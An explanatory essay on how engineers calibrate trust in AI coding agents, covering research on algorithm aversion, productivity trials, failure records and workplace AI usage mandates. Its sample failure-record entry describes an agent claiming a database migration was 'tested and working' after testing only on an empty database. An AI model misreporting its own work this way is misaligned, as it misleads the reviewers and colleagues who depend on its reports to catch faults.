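Testers who see many failures may also start rejecting good work. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described one form of this problem, which they called "algorithm aversion". They found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes lose confidence in it faster than in a human who makes similar mistakes. In their experiments, this could happen even when people had seen the algorithm outperform the human.

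In 2018, the same researchers reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Engineers who can edit an agent's code have much more control, so aversion may be weaker with coding agents than with software whose output they can't change. A local trial may remove this advantage, because testers usually score the agent's finished attempts without correcting them. After scoring, the engineers could try repairing a few failed attempts to see how much work each one takes. An attempt that needs a two-minute correction should affect their trust less than one they have to throw away.

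One explanation for aversion is that people expect automation to be perfect, so they weigh each error too heavily. Zhang and colleagues review evidence that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. In one experiment they cite, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that a warehouse-management aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Its actual reliability was 75% for everyone. Even after using it, participants who were told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who were told 90% estimated it more accurately.

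Skeptics probably don't expect an agent to be perfect, so its failures should surprise them less. But if this result applies to agents, skeptics could keep their low expectations even after a trial in which the agent does well. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pop and colleagues in which people with high expectations responded more to changes in an aid's reliability during a simulated X-ray task. Skeptics might therefore be slower than enthusiasts to notice that a new model is better.

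### An experiment with 577 people and three error rates

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed each of 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants predicted each result before they saw it, and afterward viewed a summary that included the error rate.

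Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it drew the right diagram. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best bid is what using the tool is worth to the bidder. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, that is the probability of success times $0.50. The last column of the table shows this value if the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen.

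| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People who saw more failures bid less, as Anthis and colleagues expected. But the average bid fell by only 6 cents between the best and worst versions of the tool, while the tool's value fell by 20 cents. In Lee and See's terms, participants' trust had poor resolution. Every group undervalued the tool, and the gap was largest when it worked best.

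The comparison is rough. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so low bids may reflect the effort involved or doubts about their own skill. They may also reflect a dislike of losing money. The experiment didn't compare the tool with a human assistant, so it did not test algorithm aversion directly. Still, the bids don't suggest that confidence collapses after a few errors.

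Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones. The average bid was $0.23 after simple failures and $0.25 after complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis did find this effect among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI and had seen five failures. Earlier research on conventional automation, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that failures on easy tasks damage trust more. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that botches a trivial fix will put an engineer off more than one that fails on a difficult migration.

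These participants watched a fixed set of attempts, whereas skeptical testers look for failures. If the engineers' trust depends on how many failures they remember, the 12 they found among the hard tasks will make them too wary of the agent on everyday tickets. They can check this by predicting the agent's success rate on a new batch of random tasks and comparing it with the actual rate. If they predict 70% and the agent succeeds on 93%, their search for failures has probably made them too pessimistic.

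Even an accurate estimate of an agent's reliability won't necessarily help a tester spot a faulty result. Merritt and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found no evidence that people who adjusted better to changes in an aid's reliability were better at identifying its failures. An engineer who knows that 40% of database changes fail has reason to check them all, but still needs to understand the database to find the faulty line.

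### Whether ordinary use would teach the same lesson

Employees may not learn how far to trust an agent just by using it, which gives an organization a reason to run the trial. In a METR study from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when the tools were allowed, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 40%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

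The developers misjudged their speed, which is harder to observe than whether code works. Someone who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, but they find out immediately when a change breaks the tests. People should therefore learn from ordinary use about failures that show up quickly, but they can't learn that way about errors that nobody notices or that surface months later. A local trial is most useful for finding these errors.

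The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began another experiment in August 2025 with a larger group and newer tools, but concluded that the results were unreliable. More and more developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated benefit too small. METR says, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

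The refusals show how strongly these developers had come to rely on AI, but not whether that reliance was justified. The 2025 trial still shows that skilled people can use a tool repeatedly and misjudge even whether it helps or hinders them.

Developers may be better at judging which tasks suit AI than at judging its overall effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the later data and estimated an average speed-up of 6%, and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would make substantially faster. They made these predictions before knowing whether they would be allowed to use AI, so the predictions seem to contain some real knowledge. But the same refusals affect these figures. If the pattern is real, everyday experience gives engineers a rough idea of which tasks suit AI best, and a local trial can add the success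 rates they lack.

### How long the effect lasts

The Berlin experiments followed people for at most two hours after an early failure. Manzey and colleagues note that in real work these effects develop over months and years. Another experiment trained 45 people on a simulated control system and tested them a week later. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to make errors when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test. The experiment suggests that people can still be unprotected against specific kinds of failure a week after training, but it doesn't show that the protection itself lasts that long.

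No known experiment has measured whether people who tested an AI agent were still checking it more carefully months later. The engineers' care may well fade, because after the trial they will see hundreds of good changes and have less time to examine each one. This research suggests that they will at first accept fewer faulty database changes, because they have seen those fail. They may be hardly any more alert to other kinds of failure, and they may reject or over-check more good work on ordinary tickets.

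A lasting effect wouldn't always be welcome either. If a new model writes reliable database scripts, engineers who remember the old failures may keep checking every line after it has stopped being worth the time. When the team retests the agent after an update, the original testers should therefore run some of the tasks themselves, so that they see which failures are gone and which remain.

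## How test results reach colleagues who did not test

The two engineers tested the agent, but most of the people who use it will never have watched it fail. The trial helps these colleagues only if the engineers write down what they found and the colleagues read or hear about it, then change what they check. The last step is the least certain. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely than others to approve some actions without close review.

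*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to AI tools that organizations offer to customers, patients or employees. It distinguishes between being skeptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. A colleague who has read the failure record may doubt a database script but not check it, or check it and miss the fault. Nearly all the reviewed studies measured reliance, but few measured skepticism or checking, so it is often unclear why a warning did or didn't work.

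### Lessons about where an AI fails

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee et al., 2023) tested whether people can learn an AI's weak spots from short lessons. In one task, participants decided whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Each lesson covered one kind of case. Participants judged an example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and then read a rule describing that kind of case, along with how accurate people and the AI were on it. They repeated any lesson they had got wrong.

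During the test, some participants saw on-screen recommendations about when to use or ignore the AI. The traffic-light study had 50 people in each group. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
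| With the AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With the AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points (corrected p = 0.042). They didn't help with the exam questions, perhaps because GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes already expressed uncertainty. Recommendations didn't reliably improve accuracy on either task. On traffic lights, people who had taken the lessons chose the AI's answer for 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% for people who had not, so the lessons didn't work by making people warier.

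Everyone who worked with the AI had first read a card giving its accuracy overall and on several kinds of image. The AI was right 90% of the time when a photograph contained more than five traffic lights, for example, but 62% of the time when there were one to four. The card resembles a failure record, and people who used the AI with only the card did no better than people working alone. No group used the AI without the card, so the card may still have helped, but the result gives a reason to doubt that sending colleagues a page of failure rates is enough.

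Colleagues need someone to tell them the pattern in the AI's mistakes. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, participants had to work out for themselves where the AI went wrong, and only half described it accurately. Those who did performed better. The engineers should therefore not just share a folder of failed attempts.

Mozannar and colleagues also chose their lessons by looking for cases where people's habits of using or ignoring the AI were wrong. If everyone already checks database scripts, a lesson about them adds little. To learn where colleagues misjudge the agent, the engineers could ask a few of them to predict which of ten old tickets it got right. Mittal and colleagues asked users who had never experienced a given type of failure how easy it would be to notice. The engineers could ask their colleagues the same question, then compare the failures they expect to catch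 with the ones they actually catch.

### Descriptions shown next to the work

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, put information about the AI's errors beside each item instead of teaching it in advance. They asked 225 people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. For each task, one group had no AI, another had AI suggestions, and a third also saw notes on the kinds of item the AI often got wrong, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Of the 30 items each person judged, the AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones but only 3 of the 10 of the kinds it often got wrong.

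People who saw the notes were more accurate than people with no AI by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds, with no difference on satellite images. But they weren't significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without notes. With about 25 people per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Blanchard and colleagues credit the notes with better error checking and more appropriate reliance "across three domains", which goes beyond their results.

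The notes clearly helped people correct the AI in only one case, which was telling apart two kinds of woodpecker. Most people could do this on their own, but they did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and the notes reversed that drop. When people judged whether reviews were fake, knowing that the AI was probably wrong didn't help them decide. A warning about database scripts could fail in the same way if readers can't find the fault, so it needs to include a check they can run.

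The notes also seemed to make people rely more on the AI for items that had no note. This helped in the experiment, because the AI was right on 95% of those items. The same effect would be dangerous if a failure record were incomplete, since colleagues may assume that any task missing from the record is safe. So the engineers should also list the kinds of work they never tested.

Ratings of trust in the AI did not differ significantly between people who saw the notes and those who didn't, so a trust survey may not show whether a failure record works.

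Both experiments asked people for quick judgments about single items, either right after the instructions or with the notes in front of them. A colleague reviewing an agent's work may have read the failure record weeks earlier.

### General warnings

The easiest way to pass on a trial's results is to warn everyone that the agent makes mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they review. In one experiment they describe, discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

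*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which the warning made no meaningful difference to medical students' diagnoses. According to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, the students already gave ChatGPT's advice unusually little weight, and the researchers suggested that further caution has little effect below a certain level of credibility. A general warning may likewise have little effect on engineers who already doubt the agent.

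General warnings can still work, though not dependably. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Three measures reduced overreliance but generally also made people reject more good advice: a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Only the disclaimer improved people's choice of when to rely on the AI, and only on the logic questions.

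In a survey of 239 practitioners reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code changes than human-written ones. But the paper also cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which telling 385 developers that a revision came from an AI had no clear effect on whether they accepted it. Developers accepted more faulty revisions when the code was complex, regardless of the label.

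The main argument for specific descriptions is that they direct checking to where failures are most common. By the engineers' estimates, 1,000 tickets include 40 database changes and about 66 failures, 16 of them in database changes. Colleagues with time to check 40 tickets thoroughly will find two or three failures if they pick tickets at random, but 16 if they check the database changes. The direct evidence is weaker than this arithmetic. The closest thing to a comparison is the bird and review experiment, in which everyone with the AI had been told that it was 90% accurate, and adding specific notes brought no significant overall gain.

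### Letting colleagues be fooled once

If seeing failures first-hand changes people more than hearing about them, colleagues could go through a small part of the trial themselves. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes something similar for teaching people about AI, and suggests that students who have been fooled by an AI's mistake will resist the next one better than students who have only been told that such mistakes happen. The idea comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who argued in 1961 that hearing a weakened form of an argument helps people resist the full version later, much as a vaccine protects against a disease.

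This is an untested hypothesis. It rests on informal observations from teaching, including a course with 57 students and no control group. One student let an AI design a whole application, which then silently produced wrong results during a live demonstration. The student called this "humiliating" and afterward designed the structure personally and wrote tests for the AI's code. Komissarov acknowledges that someone who already believes the theory may notice the students who fit it. A proper trial would randomly assign people to guided failures, ordinary instruction or nothing, and measure their decisions after a delay, because in research on misinformation the effect of this kind of training weakens after about 13 days without a reminder.

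Even long training doesn't make people immune to AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning when the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions than when the suggestions were sound. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

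The engineers could still try a 15-minute version. Each colleague reviews two of the agent's old database changes, one of them faulty, and then learns which one failed and why. This follows the order of the traffic-light lessons, in which learners made a judgment, got feedback, and then learned the rule. The share of colleagues who miss the fault is also useful information.

### Whose opinion spreads

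Many colleagues will never open the failure record, but will hear what the testers thought of the agent. Most of the evidence on how these opinions spread comes from practitioners' reports. In LeadDev's *Why engineers lose trust in AI-coding tools* (2026), Alyson van Hardenberg, an engineering director at the software company Honeycomb, says that bad first impressions are hard to undo and spread by word of mouth. The most damaging experience, in this account, is "this tool led me somewhere wrong and I didn't catch it". Van Hardenberg also says that other people's views of a tool drift toward a respected engineer's opinion, even if their own experience was different.

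LeadDev supports this with Solomon Asch's 1951 conformity experiments, in which people went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. But those experiments tested group pressure, and provide little evidence about the influence of one admired expert.

Superhuman, which makes an email app, deliberately used such an expert. Houssier, who led engineering there, describes the case in *How leaders win over their team's biggest AI skeptics*. The company's chief architect, as cynical about AI as the rest of the team, had examined the coding tools and found them not good enough. Six months later the architect tried them again, saw potential, began using them daily and gave a talk to the other engineers. Houssier says the team concluded that the tools must have merit if this person took them seriously. The team later labeled about 70% of its code changes as made with AI. However, the tools had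 improved in the meantime, and the company had offered to pay for whichever ones people wanted, so the talk may explain only part of the adoption.

There is a logical reason for a skeptic's approval to carry more weight. Suppose colleagues think the agent is equally likely to be good or poor. An enthusiast would approve 95% of good agents and 80% of poor ones, while a skeptic would approve 60% of good agents and 10% of poor ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent is good after someone approves it is

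P(good | approval) = P(approval | good) / [P(approval | good) + P(approval | poor)]

because the two equal starting chances cancel out. The enthusiast's approval raises the chance from 50% to 0.95/1.75, or 54%. The skeptic's raises it to 0.60/0.70, or 86%. Rejections work the other way. The skeptic's rejection lowers the chance to 31%, but the enthusiast's lowers it to 20%, because enthusiasts so rarely reject anything. A manager should therefore pay close attention when an enthusiast gives up on an agent.

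Colleagues' respect for a tester may matter more than the tester's skepticism. Superhuman's architect was both a skeptic and the engineer everyone looked up to, so we can't tell from that case which mattered more. LeadDev's *Your AI champions are the key to engineering adoption* (2026) reports that other companies spread AI tools through enthusiasts. In it, an engineer at the software company Carta says the person demonstrating a tool has to be "an existing trusted peer". An enthusiast whom colleagues trust may therefore persuade them better than a skeptic they dislike.

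Persuading colleagues is also different from helping them judge the agent's work. If the engineers say only that they now favor using it, colleagues may start accepting all of its work, including the database scripts. Blanchard and colleagues warn that promoting an AI tool as already vetted encourages users to treat its output as checked. Telling colleagues that "our toughest critics approved it" could have that effect.

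### When one group gains and another cleans up

Colleagues also need to hear about failures that appear after the trial. Majors, a co-founder of Honeycomb, argues that the people who benefit from AI-written code are often not the ones who deal with its consequences. Her example, a composite of several conference talks, is a speaker who describes finishing huge projects in weeks, while other teams at the same company spend months cleaning up. The speaker may not know about the cleanup, because people announce successes at company meetings and conferences but discuss problems in on-call rotations, incident reviews and private messages. Enthusiasts and skeptics therefore have "no natural feedback loop" between them, and each group's experience confirms what it already believed.

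Majors relies on anecdotes and does not measure how often the problem occurs. She also acknowledges the gains, citing the software company Fin, which reported tripling its merged code changes per person in nine months while its downtime fell by 35%. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in a two-week trial. Testers who run old tickets on a copy of the system find faults in the code, but they don't see how much work it takes another team to maintain that code six months later. Whoever repairs the agent's work should be able to add to the failure record, and the person who submitted the work should receive a copy.

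Majors suggests that people who announce a success should ask other teams about its costs, and that people who complain about costs should also say what the work achieved. She would then have teams stop arguing over whether to trust AI and ask the skeptics what it would take for them to feel comfortable shipping code without reading it. Possible answers include better tests, limits on the damage one change can do, closer monitoring of live systems, and starting with something unimportant. In a follow-up on her blog, charity.wtf (2026), she denies that she is telling teams to abandon code review now.

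The two engineers can answer the question by restating their opinion as a list of conditions. They might agree to stop reading small bug fixes in well-tested modules after 100 randomly chosen ones without a failure, provided the team can reverse any change within minutes. For database changes, they might require a successful run on a copy of customer data and still want to read the script.

### Verdicts that outlive the version

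An early verdict on an agent can spread through a company and persist after the agent has changed. Majors gives an industry-wide example on charity.wtf. For most of 2025, she writes, it was reasonable to think that AI-generated code was poor and might always be. In her view, Claude Opus 4.5 settled the question that November, but she did not realize it until January, and many people around her took longer.

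Unfavorable verdicts may last longer than favorable ones because colleagues who think the agent is bad avoid it, so they don't find out if it improves. Those who think it is good keep using it and see at least its obvious failures. Repetition makes this worse, because a newcomer who hears ten people say the agent can't handle database changes may count ten opinions, although all of them come from the same two-week trial.

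Superhuman's experience partly supports this worry. The architect's poor opinion lasted about six months, until a second trial overturned it and colleagues followed. So a verdict can change when someone respected has a reason to test again. It is hard to know how typical this is, because podcasts about winning over skeptics feature the ones who were won over. No known study has measured how long colleagues keep acting on a tester's verdict after a model update.

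The simplest protection is to give every verdict an expiry date. Superhuman's engineers kept a shared list of what worked, what didn't, and what looked promising enough to try again in three months. The team can likewise set a retest date for each entry in its failure record, and retest sooner if the model changes.

### What a failure record contains

A useful entry starts with a name that shows colleagues what to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes instructions for labeling failures in agents' logs. A name should describe observable behavior, in a form such as "premature [action] before [required condition]", and avoid vague labels such as "reasoning failure" or "confusion". Each failure needs a quotation from the log as evidence. Confidence should be highest when a test result or a user's correction plainly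 contradicts the agent's claim, and lower when the labeler had to infer what went wrong.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions for users be actionable, simple, and limited to behavior that is common or has serious consequences. They warn that people start to ignore messages they see constantly. The engineers can therefore record all 16 types of failure they found but send colleagues only the few that matter most, along with a short list of work the agent does well.

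The entry below is invented, and uses the results of the engineers' trial.

| Part of the entry | Database changes |
|---|---|
| Name | Premature claim of success before testing on realistic data |
| What happens | The script runs on the empty test database, then stops partway through real customer data, usually at old records with blank fields |
| How often | 8 of 20 randomly chosen database changes (95% interval 19% to 64%), compared with 3 of 58 other tasks |
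| How often people do it | 2 of the same 20 changes, as colleagues first wrote them |
| What the agent reported | "Migration tested and working" |
| What the log shows | One test, on a database with no records |
| Warning signs | None in the agent's summary or the automatic tests |
| What to do | Run the script on the copy of customer data before approving it. If it fails, pass it to the billing team |
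| Confidence | High, because the failed runs contradict the agent's reports |
| Not tested | Changes that delete tables, and anything in the payments database |
| Version | The agent's standard setup on November 16, 2026 |
| Retest | When the model, tools or instructions change, or by February 16, 2027 |
| Owner | The engineer who ran the trial, who also collects new cases from the on-call team |

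The comparison with people matters because a 40% failure rate would mean something different if colleagues' own scripts failed just as often. The entry also needs an owner to answer questions and remove it when it is out of date.

Few colleagues will remember all this when they review a change, so the team can show a shorter version whenever the agent edits the database: "About 4 in 10 of these scripts fail on customer data. Run this one on the copy first." Since only 4% of tickets would trigger the message, colleagues are less likely to ignore it. The experiments on such messages had mixed results, so the team should count how many people run the script on the copy, and automate that step if too few do.

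## How it compares with usage mandates

Skeptics test an agent before the organization decides whether anyone will use it. Under a usage mandate, management first requires employees to use AI tools, and employees then learn on the job what the tools do well. Mandates became more common in 2025 and 2026, and many skeptics now work under one.

### The instruction, the measure and the consequence

Management usually backs the instruction by tracking how much each person uses the tools, and sometimes with a reward or penalty. Many companies count tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In *The Pulse*, Orosz describes a Salesforce desktop widget that showed engineers their spending on two AI coding tools next to an expected minimum, then $170 a month in total. An engineering manager at Meta told Orosz (2026), for *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, that managers consider token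 use when they compare engineers' performance. High use alone doesn't count in an engineer's favor, but low use combined with little impact looks especially bad.

Other companies set a target for the share of work done with AI. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a Chinese article on AI use in performance reviews, describes an internet company in Shenzhen that wants AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code and lowers quarterly ratings for those who fall short. Even an unofficial count of AI use can work like a target. Amazon told employees that token use would not affect their reviews, but several said they worried that managers watched it anyway, according to Fortune (2026).

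The European software company with the outdated Copilot setup chose a particularly poor measure. In the summer of 2025, its leaders declared the company "AI-first" after an offsite meeting, which in practice meant a Copilot subscription for anyone who asked. They later made lines of code generated by Copilot the official metric for whether this was working. Enthusiasts and skeptics at the company agreed that counting lines created bad incentives, and a senior engineer told Orosz that developers reacted badly to the decision. The count also covered only certain code editors, so an engineer who used Copilot heavily from the command line would have counted as a non-user.

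The metric didn't count using AI to research a problem or find a bug. It also couldn't show why use was low. Some developers may have avoided Copilot because its default model was so old, and a manager who saw only the line count could have mistaken that reasonable judgment for resistance to AI.

### Two hundred queries a month

The most detailed study of a mandate, *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), covers a Chinese medical-device company. It uses the text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees sent to the company's internal AI assistant. The assistant answered questions about products, customers and regulations, so it was a chatbot, not an agent. In March 2025, its first month, only 14.8% of employees tried it. The company then required 200 queries a month from everyone outside production. Employees who missed the quota received a formal warning the first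 time and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay if they missed it repeatedly.

By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. But among people who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use more than doubled in the last workdays of the month, as the deadline approached. Gong and colleagues classified 31% of the queries as exact repeats or unrelated to work.

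In July, headquarters cut the target to 100 after employees complained that 200 took too much time. Some branches switched at once, others switched months later, and 15 never did, so the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

| Effect of lowering the target to 100 | Change per employee per month |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (about 30%) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
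| Other work-related queries | −2.7 (could be due to chance) |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% |

The higher target had therefore mostly produced useless extra queries. Even employees who had tried the assistant voluntarily before the mandate sent fewer repeated or off-task queries once the target fell. The sales figure is less certain because it covers only about 500 people in eight branches, but it stayed similar when the researchers left out any one branch.

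The study shows the effect of weakening a mandate, not of introducing one. All branches began the 200-query rule together, so some employees who started using the assistant that spring might have done so anyway. Gong and colleagues also could not see whether anyone used the answers, or whether the answers were right.

Software engineers have found similar ways to meet their targets. One at Microsoft told Orosz they had asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it prototype features that nobody intended to build. The engineer was new to the company and afraid of appearing to use too little AI. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that awarded titles such as "Token Legend", and the company's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Meta removed the leaderboard soon after the press reported on it. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use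 AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that by July 2026 employers were changing their incentives as the costs became a problem.

### More use without better judgment

A mandate can raise use without changing whether people trust the agent or accept the right parts of its work. Suppose two teams each have 1,000 tickets, including 40 database changes, and each gives 900 tickets to the agent. The first team keeps all the database changes for people, and the second gives them all to the agent. Both teams report 90% use, but at the failure rates the two engineers estimated, the agent fails about 45 times on the first team's tickets and 59 times on the second's.

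The few available findings suggest that trust doesn't simply rise with use. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarizes a workplace study in which developers found AI tools more useful and enjoyable after using them regularly, but their views of the tools' trustworthiness did not change. They also reported higher productivity, though their recorded output did not change significantly. The same review lists a finding that trust rose with good experiences but did not fall significantly with bad ones. If that is common, months of required use could make people trust an agent more whether or not the agent is trustworthy.

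Mandates may also make reliance worse. Conaway (2026), writing for DORA, a research program on software teams, warns in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* that developers under pressure to maximize output may accept poor AI-written code without reviewing it thoroughly. Conaway presents this as a likely consequence, not a measured one. Huxiu quotes an employee who was required to use AI and deliberately left its mistakes uncorrected, for fear of being fired once it had really learned. This employee could see the errors, so a test of discernment would not have revealed the problem.

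Pressure to adopt AI can also keep failures out of a team's records. *AI Adoption is an Org Design Problem* (Mannix, 2026) discusses a 404 Media report about Proton, the privacy software company. An employee suggested continuing to do some security tests by hand instead of with AI, and the chief executive called this "loser thinking". Even if the employee was wrong about the tests, colleagues who see such an exchange have less reason to report the next problem, whereas a skeptic assigned to find failures has permission to report them.

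Amazon encouraged its engineers to use agents heavily. In March 2026, after several outages, its retail division began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. A briefing note, which Orosz quotes from the Financial Times, listed AI-assisted changes as one of several factors in the outages, so the outages can't be blamed on pressure to use AI. The rule depends on who submits a change, not on what the change does. With a failure record, a company could instead have those senior engineers review the kinds of change that fail most.

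### Required use, voluntary use and having a say

Research on mandatory software use long predates AI mandates. In *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, Venkatesh and Davis (2000) followed 156 people in four organizations that were introducing new systems. Use was mandatory in two of the organizations and voluntary in the other two. The researchers surveyed people before the system arrived and again one and three months later. The belief that important colleagues or managers wanted them to use the system had a direct effect on people's intention to use it only where use was mandatory, and this effect had faded by the third month. How useful people found the system affected their intention throughout the study in both settings. Hartwick and Barki (1994) had reported a similar difference between mandatory and voluntary users.

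The systems in these studies were far more predictable than an AI agent, and the surveys covered intentions and usefulness, not whether people could tell good output from bad. The studies still suggest that an order to use a system affects behavior most at the start, and that people later rely on their own experience. A company that wants employees to keep using an agent therefore has to make sure the agent is worth using.

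Hartwick and Barki argued in *Explaining the Role of User Participation in Information System Use* that people who help to develop a system tend to come to see it as good, important and relevant to them. This helps adoption, but it could harm calibration. Skeptics who spend two weeks configuring an agent and writing its tests may grow attached to the result and judge it too kindly, which is a reason to have someone else score their trial.

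Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes recent research by Arvind Karunakaran, Roshni Raveendhran and Tami Kim, who interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company. Employees who had to use AI said it had stripped their work of meaning, and this made them less willing to learn new skills.

The researchers also spent nearly two years observing two similar divisions of the law firm with the same AI drafting tool. One manager introduced it to paralegals as a way to produce documents faster. The other asked them which tasks bored them and what they had never had time to do, then gave them training, weekly lunches to share what they had learned, and time to experiment. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more and experimented with it 70% more than those in the first.

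The two divisions differed in many ways in how they introduced the tool, so the study can't show how much of this came from asking people what they wanted. It measured use, and more use of a legal drafting tool is good only if the paralegals also catch its mistakes. Experimenting at least gives people a chance to find them. More than half of employees have less say over new technology at work than they would like, according to a Gallup and Jobs for the Future report cited in a Washington Post article, which is excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

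### What a mandate can do that a small trial can't

The evidence on seeing failures first-hand provides the best argument for mandates, which give the whole company direct experience with agents. If people learn more from watching an agent fail than from reading about it, a trial by two engineers teaches those two more than it teaches colleagues who only read the failure record. People who never use an agent can't learn where it fails or succeeds on their own work.

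Mandates can also correct outdated opinions by making people who dismissed an early tool try its successor. About 30% of developers in DORA's research trust AI output little or not at all. Conaway acknowledges that usage tracking can push hesitant developers to experiment. At Superhuman, a respected architect retested the tools after six months, even though no mandate required it. A company without such a person could wait much longer for a retest.

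Simply offering a tool may achieve little. Only about one in seven employees at the medical-device company tried theirs in the month before the mandate. Intercom, the customer-service software company now called Fin, also gave its engineers several AI coding tools before it set any target. Some tasks became slightly faster or more enjoyable, but AI Engineer (2026) reports that by mid-2025 the tools had not fundamentally changed how the organization built software. The most common reason engineers there gave for not trying new tools was lack of time. A mandate that comes with time to experiment removes that obstacle, and without a mandate, a busy manager may not set aside that time.

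Waiting also has risks. Majors thinks teams that wait could lose to competitors before the evidence is settled. Her company, Honeycomb, asked all its staff in August 2025 to double their productivity within a year, but she considers forcing people a last resort because those who object usually have good reasons. A company could also use its usage counts to learn from people instead of ranking them. Shopify renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard", and its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are doing, which would expose anyone who was only inflating their numbers.

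These are good reasons to make people try an agent, but weaker reasons to make them keep using it or to set a high quota. Employees learn from 200 queries only if they pay attention to the answers, and about a third of the queries at the medical-device company didn't need an answer. Employees also learn nothing from required use about mistakes that nobody discovers, which a trial on finished tickets can reveal.

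### What Intercom's target achieved

Intercom is the best-known success. In *2×*, published in mid-2025, chief technology officer Darragh Curran told research and development staff that they should double their productivity within 12 months. The company measured this by merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into the main codebase after review. Curran described the target as part of what the company expected of engineers, designers and product managers. He acknowledged that people might game the measure and advised against using it alone to judge individuals.

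This target was for output, but the company later set one for usage. After choosing Claude Code as its main agent, it aimed to have the agent drive more than 80% of changes within six weeks, then raised the goal to 95%. The results below come from the company's own account in spring 2026.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Merged changes per R&D employee | Doubled in nine months |
| Known defects waiting for repair in one core backlog | Down 54% since the start of 2026 |
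| Downtime from faulty code changes | Down 35% over 11 months |
| Structural quality of code, by automated analysis | Declined as AI use grew, then improved for five weeks |
| Changes written by an agent | 93.6% |
| Changes approved without a human reviewer | 19.2% |

Majors writes that output tripled in nine months, but Intercom says it doubled in nine months and tripled over 16. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, gives the same figures as Intercom. These figures imply that output per person had already grown by about half in the roughly seven months before the target. The target therefore can't explain the whole increase, and models also got much better during the later doubling.

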